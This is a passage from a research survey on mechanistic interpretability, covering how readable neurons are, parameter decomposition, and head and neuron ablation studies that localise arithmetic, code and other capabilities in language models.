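Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

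Cammarata has estimated how many neurons have a single job in a language model, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

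Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single concept. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could count those as two or three concepts. The size of a unit therefore depends on the judge's criteria, much as it depends in autoencoders on the dictionary size the researcher chooses before training.

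The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also sorted each neuron's activations by the neurons that drove them and the neurons that used them, and found that most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than any other.

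Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what another model could do with it. Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. Switching the neuron off caused damage, and the predicted values undid 73% of the part that such a replacement could undo. The paper acknowledges that some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

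Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output. They translated each neuron's fixed vector into words with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a vector at one layer affects the model's output. They found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing if moved to most other layers. They also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, like the "John" neuron. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients from some positions in the text corrupt the tool's estimates, and they have since built a version that reduces this problem.

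Readability of this kind has some practical value. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. But the case for neurons isn't settled. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit to describe the model's internal activity accurately and to keep a clear meaning across different texts. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both conditions, and proposes other units instead.

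### How many neurons one token needs

The 92.2% figure came from a single model. In November 2026, a group posting as inneratom-ai replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements of 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group looked for the smallest share of neurons it could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The other families that don't use mixture-of-experts showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

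| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter limit. A 2.9% rise still matters more than it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a 4.8% rise returned the loss to its level after 27% of training.

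inneratom-ai also qualified the Goodfire result itself. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The router may also flatter the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective on the tokens the router had sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method had grouped the tokens instead. Much of the apparent order there came from sorting the tokens first. The group hasn't yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

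This reply is compatible with Cammarata's claim about jobs, because whether a unit is readable and whether a capability is confined to a few units are separate questions. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one obvious job, the model would still use about 286,000 of them to predict one token. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap found behind single facts are also readable but numerous. In the modular addition network, by contrast, individual neurons make little sense, but the network's method is confined to ten directions.

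The figure of 286,000 is far larger than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. They used a different model, but the main difference is in what they measured. The 200 are the neurons whose activity has to change with the subject for the verb to change, while all the others stay at their average level. The 286,000 are the neurons that have to be on at all for the model to continue ordinary text, which requires grammar, facts and style together. A capability defined by a narrow contrast between two prompts will nearly always look smaller than one defined by a whole task.

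### Splitting the weights

Neurons, autoencoder features and transcoder features all describe activity. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motivation: if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, then the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method treats each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

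$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

so that the output for an input $x$ is the sum of the vectors $u_c$, each multiplied by $v_c^\top x$. Each piece detects one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. ROME's edit to a single fact has the same form. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

Any matrix can be divided this way in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three: the pieces add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues added a stricter test in their method, VPD. A second network predicts which pieces are needed for each token. The output must then stay the same when all the other pieces are switched off, when any combination of them is partly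 on, and when an optimiser picks the most damaging combination.

This rules out some descriptions that would pass a simple ablation test. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as needed. It also discourages splitting a broad piece into many narrow, overlapping ones. If only one of these were marked as needed for each text, turning on some of the others would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so in this case the researchers' choice of size did not determine the number of units.

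Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205. Most pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads. In the second layer, for instance, one head attended mainly to the previous token, and a researcher using the usual methods would have labelled it a previous-token head. But other heads in the layer did some of the same work. The head was the wrong unit for this behaviour, because a single pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, produced it across all of these heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the heads' attention to recent tokens.

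The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the 205 or so needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The model's predictions held up fairly well after 20 steps of the damaging search, but after 160 steps they no longer resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete resistance to this search desirable, but they leave open how much is enough.

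*Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, by the developers of VPD, described the method as more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise in a test on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a judge model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge was right 20% of the time for VPD, which is chance, and 62% of the time for Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's own method. The pieces their method found also overlapped far less in the tokens on which they were active (0.03 against 0.44 for VPD, where 1 means identical). Their method ties each piece to one feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, without using a training signal from the end of the network.

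Cao and colleagues also applied their method to the naming task in GPT-2 small. Without using the known circuit in training, they found pieces for its main steps inside heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. But their method drops VPD's tests with random and damaging combinations, which had given mixed or worse results. Those tests discourage splitting, so the number of pieces may again depend on the number the researcher allows. In models as large as Qwen-3-8B, they have decomposed only single matrices, and no full decomposition of a large model exists yet.

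Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, start from a capability to avoid the computation that a full decomposition requires. They choose the inputs of interest and look only for the pieces that process them, while one large catch-all piece handles everything else. From a small four-layer transformer, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

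## Mathematics and other tasks: what switching off heads, blocks or neurons shows

Researchers can also start from a capability and, without splitting up any weights, switch off parts of a model to see which test scores fall. Two groups did this in 2026 and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set five attention heads to zero, which cut one model's score on school maths problems from 82.6% to 22.1% while lowering its average on four general tests by one point. Li and Subramani found that removing the heads and MLP blocks behind a task hurt performance on that task hardly more than removing those behind a different task. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the two groups switched off.

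### Finding five heads among a thousand

The obvious way to find the five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that matter most for maths is to switch off each head in turn, leave off the one whose removal lowers the maths score most, and repeat the search four more times. This takes 5,120 runs of the maths test. Bair and colleagues instead switched off many heads at once and then worked out which ones had caused the drop in score. They borrowed the idea from compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

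Suppose a model has seven heads and scores 80% with all of them on. Three tests with different heads off give these results.

| Test | Heads off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 80% |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |

If only one head matters, it must be head 5, because no other head is off in tests 1 and 3 and on in test 2. But other explanations fit the scores equally well. Heads 1 and 4 could each contribute 30 points, or removing head 7 could lower the score by 30 points while removing head 2 raises it by 30. Each of these explanations needs two effects with a total size of 60 points, whereas the head 5 explanation needs only one effect of 30.

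The method prefers explanations with a small total. It uses a regression called the Lasso, which finds the effects $x_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

Here $M$ is the number of tests, $y_i$ is the score in test $i$, $\beta_0$ is the score with every head on, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is off in test $i$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the total size of the effects, which works like the penalty on activity in a sparse autoencoder. The capability depends on the heads with the most negative effects $x_j$. In theory, the number of tests needed to find $k$ such heads among $N$ grows only as $k\log(N/k)$.

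For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests with about 20 heads switched off in each, balanced so that every head was off about equally often. Switching off the five heads this procedure picked lowered the maths score by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the five picked by the 5,120-test search and 47.9 for the five that did the most damage when each head was tested once (1,024 tests). However, the researchers also had to choose the number of tests and the share of heads to switch off. Running every combination they recommend trying takes 1,800 tests, which is more than testing each head once.

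The method also assumes that the effects of removing heads add up. This is false for heads that back each other up, like the pair in the invented example, and only a test with both heads off would reveal such a pair. In 100 tests with 2% of the heads off, a given pair is off together 0.04 times on average, so the method will nearly always miss these pairs. A head missing from its list may still be important.

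The lists are only partly stable. With 100 tests, the method's top five contained on average a third of the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. Bair and colleagues attribute this to fewer than five heads being important. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing just L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13 lowered the maths score by 35 points, and the other heads on the list mattered less.

### Maths, code, rhyming and swearing

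The table gives scores before and after removing five heads, averaged over three runs of the search. The maths problems come from GSM8K, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The last column gives the number of swear words the model produced when asked for them, as a percentage of the intact model's count.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 100 → 27.0 |
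| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 100 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 100 → 20.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 100 → 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 100 → 38.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 100 → 67.4 |

None of these removals lowered the average of the four general tests by more than 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points and its score on every other test by less than three, so the effect depends on which heads are removed. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages did nearly as much damage as setting them to zero (36.3 points compared with 40.6).

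Removing heads had some side effects that the averages don't show. In HellaSwag, one of the general tests, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4% to 71.3%, and removing the rhyming heads lowered it to 70.5%.

In the larger Llama models, the maths heads also affect performance outside the dataset used to find them. Switching off the heads found on GSM8K cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on plain arithmetic from 85.3% to 25.1%. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the equivalent heads removed two thirds of the GSM8K score but only lowered the plain arithmetic score from 51.7% to 49.7%. The heads found in this smaller model may have more to do with reading or setting out a written problem than with calculating.

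The maths and code results in Bair and colleagues' paper only weakly support its conclusion that capabilities are more localized in larger models. The smallest Llama model (1B) lost the fewest points on GSM8K, but it also started with the lowest score. It lost 69% of that score, compared with 62% for the 3B model and 52% for the 8B model. The Qwen models' losses show no steady trend with size (50%, 73% and 51%, from smallest to largest). On code, every Llama model lost about a fifth of its score and every Qwen model lost over 90%, so model family mattered far more than size.

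There is better evidence that model size affects what kind of head the method finds. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one first-layer head lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. Scores on most tests in other formats barely changed. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, but the researchers found none in Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that such heads help the model handle the question's format rather than recall the knowledge the question asks for.

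All of these results concern necessity. When Bair and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping the task's heads and switching off most of the others, performance was poor. They call these experiments preliminary and give no figures, but the result is unsurprising, since five heads can't do everything a word problem requires.

### Heads that many tasks need

The search also found heads that several capabilities depended on, in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and most are in the first two layers. Without one of them, L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.2% on GSM8K and zero on plain arithmetic and both programming tests. It often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every MBPP task with a function that checks whether a number is prime. This looks like a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular skill.

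However, "universal" is a loose description, because removing L1H29 left rhyming and swearing almost unchanged, and removing L1H31 lowered the GSM8K score by 77.2 points but the MMLU score by only 0.2.

The researchers dropped universal heads from the lists behind the table above. This is a sensible way to look for specialised heads, but it means that part of the specificity comes from the selection. The results show that some heads matter mainly for maths, but leave open whether most of the heads needed for maths are like this.

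### Reuse and specificity at three granularities

Li and Subramani kept the shared parts in. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the naming task, questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Their five models had two to four billion parameters. Their measure of consistency, which they call reuse, can be written as a formula. If $C_i$ is the top tenth of the units on example $i$, and $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of the $C_i$, then over 1,000 examples

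$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Similarly, if $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses without the circuit of task $B$, the specificity gap of $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If performance on addition drops 60 points when its own circuit is switched off, and an average of 58 points when one of the other five circuits is switched off, the gap is 2 points. The addition circuit would then matter a great deal, but not for addition in particular.

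By these measures, circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific (88.6% and 0.7 points), and circuits of neurons were the reverse (3.9% and 29.4 points). In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which one might expect to be both consistent and specific. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

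| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Units in a task's circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | about 23 | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were a tenth the size of neuron circuits but otherwise much like them. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Dictionaries four times as large gave similar results.

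Attribution scores can be meaningful even when reuse is low. On the naming task, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change with the sentence. A list of units that recur across examples can therefore leave out the units that produce the answers.

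Repeating the experiments with a second attribution method gave the same contrast. Reuse was 78.4% for heads and blocks and 4.5% for neurons, and the gaps were 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons. But the two methods chose mostly different units for the same task. Their overlap was 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The contrast between granularities is therefore much better established than which units belong to any one circuit.

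### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that Bair and colleagues never switched off an MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top tenth of components for addition contained on average 42 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. Removing all the blocks stops every computation within a single position, so it would be surprising if the model could still do any task. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth was only 24 components, and for addition nearly all of them were MLP blocks. High reuse is also less impressive here, since the model has only 26 MLP blocks and so there are few alternatives.

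Li and Subramani's second attribution method partly tests this explanation. In the two Gemma models, it selected more heads and fewer blocks, and the specificity gap rose from about 1 point to about 13. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap stayed within about a point of zero, even though those circuits also contained many heads. The blocks therefore explain only some of the disagreement.

The sets of components also differ in size. Five heads are 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a tenth of the components in Llama-3.2-3B is 70 components. Removing that many is bound to affect several tasks. When Li and Subramani limited each circuit to the top 1% of components (seven in Llama-3.2-3B), the addition circuit became task-specific in most models. They report no similar change for the other tasks.

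Addition stands out in larger circuits too. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by both circuits from those found in only one, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Bair and colleagues set aside universal heads in a similar way and got the same result for arithmetic.

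The two studies also agree about multiple-choice knowledge questions. Li and Subramani found no components specific to the science questions. Bair and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads behind questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but removing the top five lowered scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. On comparable tasks, then, arithmetic has some heads and blocks of its own, but answering knowledge questions does not seem to.

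Li and Subramani's tasks include no counterpart to code, rhyming or swearing, and none requires the model to write a long answer. The evidence of specificity for these three capabilities comes from comparison with general tests. A stricter test would remove the five code heads and, separately, the five maths heads, then compare how much each removal damages both capabilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for neurons behind tasks from different cognitive domains.

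### How a language model does a sum

Arithmetic is also the task for which researchers know most about the rest of the network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, processes prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and found three stages.

1. The first MLP block adds information about each number at the number's own position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8.
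2. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the answer will appear. L16H21 copies the first number, L15H13 the second and L2H2 the operator.
3. Neurons in the MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards turn this information into a score for each possible answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. With all MLP blocks intact, six heads were enough to preserve 97% of the model's performance on addition, measured by the score of the right answer. Multiplication needed 20 heads to preserve 90%. About 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, were enough in each of the later MLP blocks.

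L16H21 and L15H13 are the same two heads that caused most of the damage when switched off in the compressed-sensing experiments. Finding them with two such different methods is good evidence that they matter. Their role also explains why they are necessary but not sufficient. L16H21 is the later neurons' main source for the first number, but those neurons are still needed to calculate with it. The ablation results alone would also be consistent with the two heads doing the arithmetic themselves.

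The neurons in the third stage each apply a simple rule, rather than carrying out a procedure like the one children learn at school or simply memorising every sum. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concern the remainder after division by a small number, the digits of the result, or whether the two numbers are equal.

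No single rule of this kind determines an answer, but a few together can. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. All three neurons therefore raise its score, making it the highest.

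Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they removed all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The damage was limited because other rules still favoured the right answer. When they instead chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular sum, removing 25 per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. Plenty of rules applied to the sums that Llama-3-8B got wrong, but on average they raised the right answer's score slightly less than they did for sums it got right.

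A bag of heuristics would produce the low neuron reuse that Li and Subramani measured. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 helps with 226 − 68 but not with 90 − 20. A rule that covers a tenth of all problems can be important for each of them and still appear in far fewer than half of the examples. In the modular addition network, by contrast, nearly every neuron takes part in every sum.

The same neurons also support arithmetic in other formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and looked for neurons from the middle layers onwards that ranked highly in all three. For Llama-3-8B, they took the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format. Using only the neurons common to all three formats preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition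 and subtraction. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. The tests left attention and the earlier layers untouched, so they concern only the last stage of the calculation.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. This result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because both runs involve the same numbers, so the copied activations already reflect the right answer. The experiment shows that these neurons can deliver an answer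 in either format, but the original error could have arisen anywhere before them, for example in the heads that bring in the numbers.

Finding the answer in a component doesn't show that the model needs that component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic circuit in which a late MLP block pointed more strongly to the right answer than any other block but was redundant when removed alone. Two late heads also pointed to the right answer, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%.

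### Scores that rise when heads are removed

Some heads make arithmetic worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, a follow-up to the compressed-sensing study, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal improves a score. They switched off each head of three models with about three billion parameters, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of them. With the best combination switched off, SmolLM3's arithmetic score on new examples rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 68.0% to 74.3%.

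The tasks also included code and two language tests, and scores rose for all twelve pairs of model and task. Nine of the gains were below three points, and some of those may be chance. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP, for instance, is eight of the 500 test problems. The larger gains in arithmetic are less likely to be chance. They mean that a model can have more ability than its score shows, and that a head can affect a task by making the model worse at it.

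Nguyen and colleagues propose that such heads result from a conflict between tasks. Suppose a model learns two tasks whose inputs both contain a number $U$, which is either 1 or −1. Task A should ignore $U$, while task B should add $aU$ to its answer. If the model gives $U$ the same weight $w$ in both, the squared errors are

$$w^2 \text{ on task A}, \qquad (a-w)^2 \text{ on task B}$$

The sum is smallest at $w = a/2$, where each error is $a^2/4$. For $a = 2$, each error is 1. If the whole weight $w$ is in one head and a researcher removes that head, the error on A falls to 0 and the error on B rises to 4. Removing a head can therefore improve one task even when the intact model has the smallest total error.

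Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention model, ordinary training from small random weights concentrates the conflicting input in particular heads. They haven't shown that this kind of conflict holds back arithmetic in SmolLM3.

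## Language and kinds of reasoning: separation into groups of neurons

Neuroscientists claim that the human brain has a separate network of regions for each of several abilities broader than arithmetic or rhyming: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects, and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel). An ordinary transformer isn't designed with such divisions, so if these abilities use different parts of a language model, training must have separated them.

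### Clusters of connections and masks over weights

Early tests of modularity used small networks and looked at connections before looking at abilities. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm then divided the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with strong links inside and weak links between them. The score of a division is

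$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all links of each neuron in the group. A low score means a clean division. Take four neurons in a chain, a–b–c–d, with links of strength 4, 1 and 4. Cutting the chain in the middle gives 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22, while grouping a with c and b with d gives 9/9 + 9/9 = 2.

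Any network with unequal weights can be divided into clusters to some extent, so Filan and colleagues also scored networks whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large image-recognition networks were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but many smaller networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The score is calculated from the weights alone, without running the network on any input, so a cluster may have no particular function.

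In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters of neurons had a function by removing each one and comparing the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters mattered more than the random groups, though the average cluster did not always.

A more direct method starts from a task and looks for weights that are sufficient for it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and then trained a mask, an on/off switch for every weight, to keep one task working with as few weights as possible. In networks that could both add and multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers, which suggests some specialisation.

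Csordás and colleagues also trained a network to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. When they removed every weight that the mask had kept for the first sum, accuracy on the second was still 94%, so the network had learned addition twice, in different places. They conclude that weight sharing depended more on where inputs and outputs were located than on how similar the operations were. This complicates the interpretation of the results that follow, because two tasks can use different weights for the same operation, and tasks that share weights may only have similar inputs or answers.

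### The language network

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localizer, which compares activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. Their units were the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer (131,072 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model), not the neurons inside MLP blocks. For each unit they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average activations in the two conditions relative to the spread of its activations, and kept the 1% of units with the highest values.

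Setting these units to zero severely impaired all ten models tested. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool". It still gave the usual ending when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. Zeroing even the top 0.125% of units greatly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle offer another explanation for this damage in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). A few coordinates in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than the others in their layer, and disturbing only these can ruin a model. If the localizer picked them, the model would break even if they had nothing to do with language. The comparison with random units can't rule this out, because a random 1% will usually miss most of the outliers. The use of t-values weakens the objection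 somewhat, because a t-value divides by the spread and so doesn't rise merely because a unit's activations are large.

The bigger problem is showing that these units are specific to language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still calculate and reason. But a model without its language units can't process the question, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, so it fails every task posed in words.

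The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding mental work, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Ablation supported a specialised group in only three of ten models for demanding mental work and four of ten for theory of mind.

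A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), reported more negative results from 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the 1% of units that the localizer ranked highest did not harm performance significantly more than zeroing random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On a maths benchmark, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did more harm. Zeroing the units picked for maths even harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than zeroing those picked for theory of mind. A unit that responds differently to two kinds of text may not be one that the model uses to answer questions about them.

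The choice of texts may also be to blame. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated a larger set, with 100 texts per condition on topics from false beliefs to economic games and moral intent, and did report causal evidence for a theory-of-mind group. They also found suggestive evidence that models reuse this group to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, so a boundary between social reasoning and language use may be hard to draw.

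### Circuits for form and for function

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead of responses. They tested whether models separate formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, follow a situation or recall facts. They chose five formal tasks, including verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five functional tasks, including the naming task and capital cities. In five models with two to eight billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task.

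They then compared each pair of circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs the other task when the rest of the model receives corrupted input. A score of 0 matches the fully corrupted model, and 1 matches the intact model. The table gives medians.

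| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits of two formal tasks share hardly more connections than any other pair of circuits. If a model had one language network, they would share most of their connections. Much of what circuits share is common to all of them, since every circuit included every MLP block, as Li and Subramani also found for addition in one of their models. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

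Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, gives better evidence of a division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster, whether the circuits were made of connections, whole heads and blocks, or single coordinates of their outputs. But one formal task's circuit recovers little of the performance on another, so the formal tasks don't share a place in the network even though their circuits can do similar things.

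### Forty-six tasks in four domains

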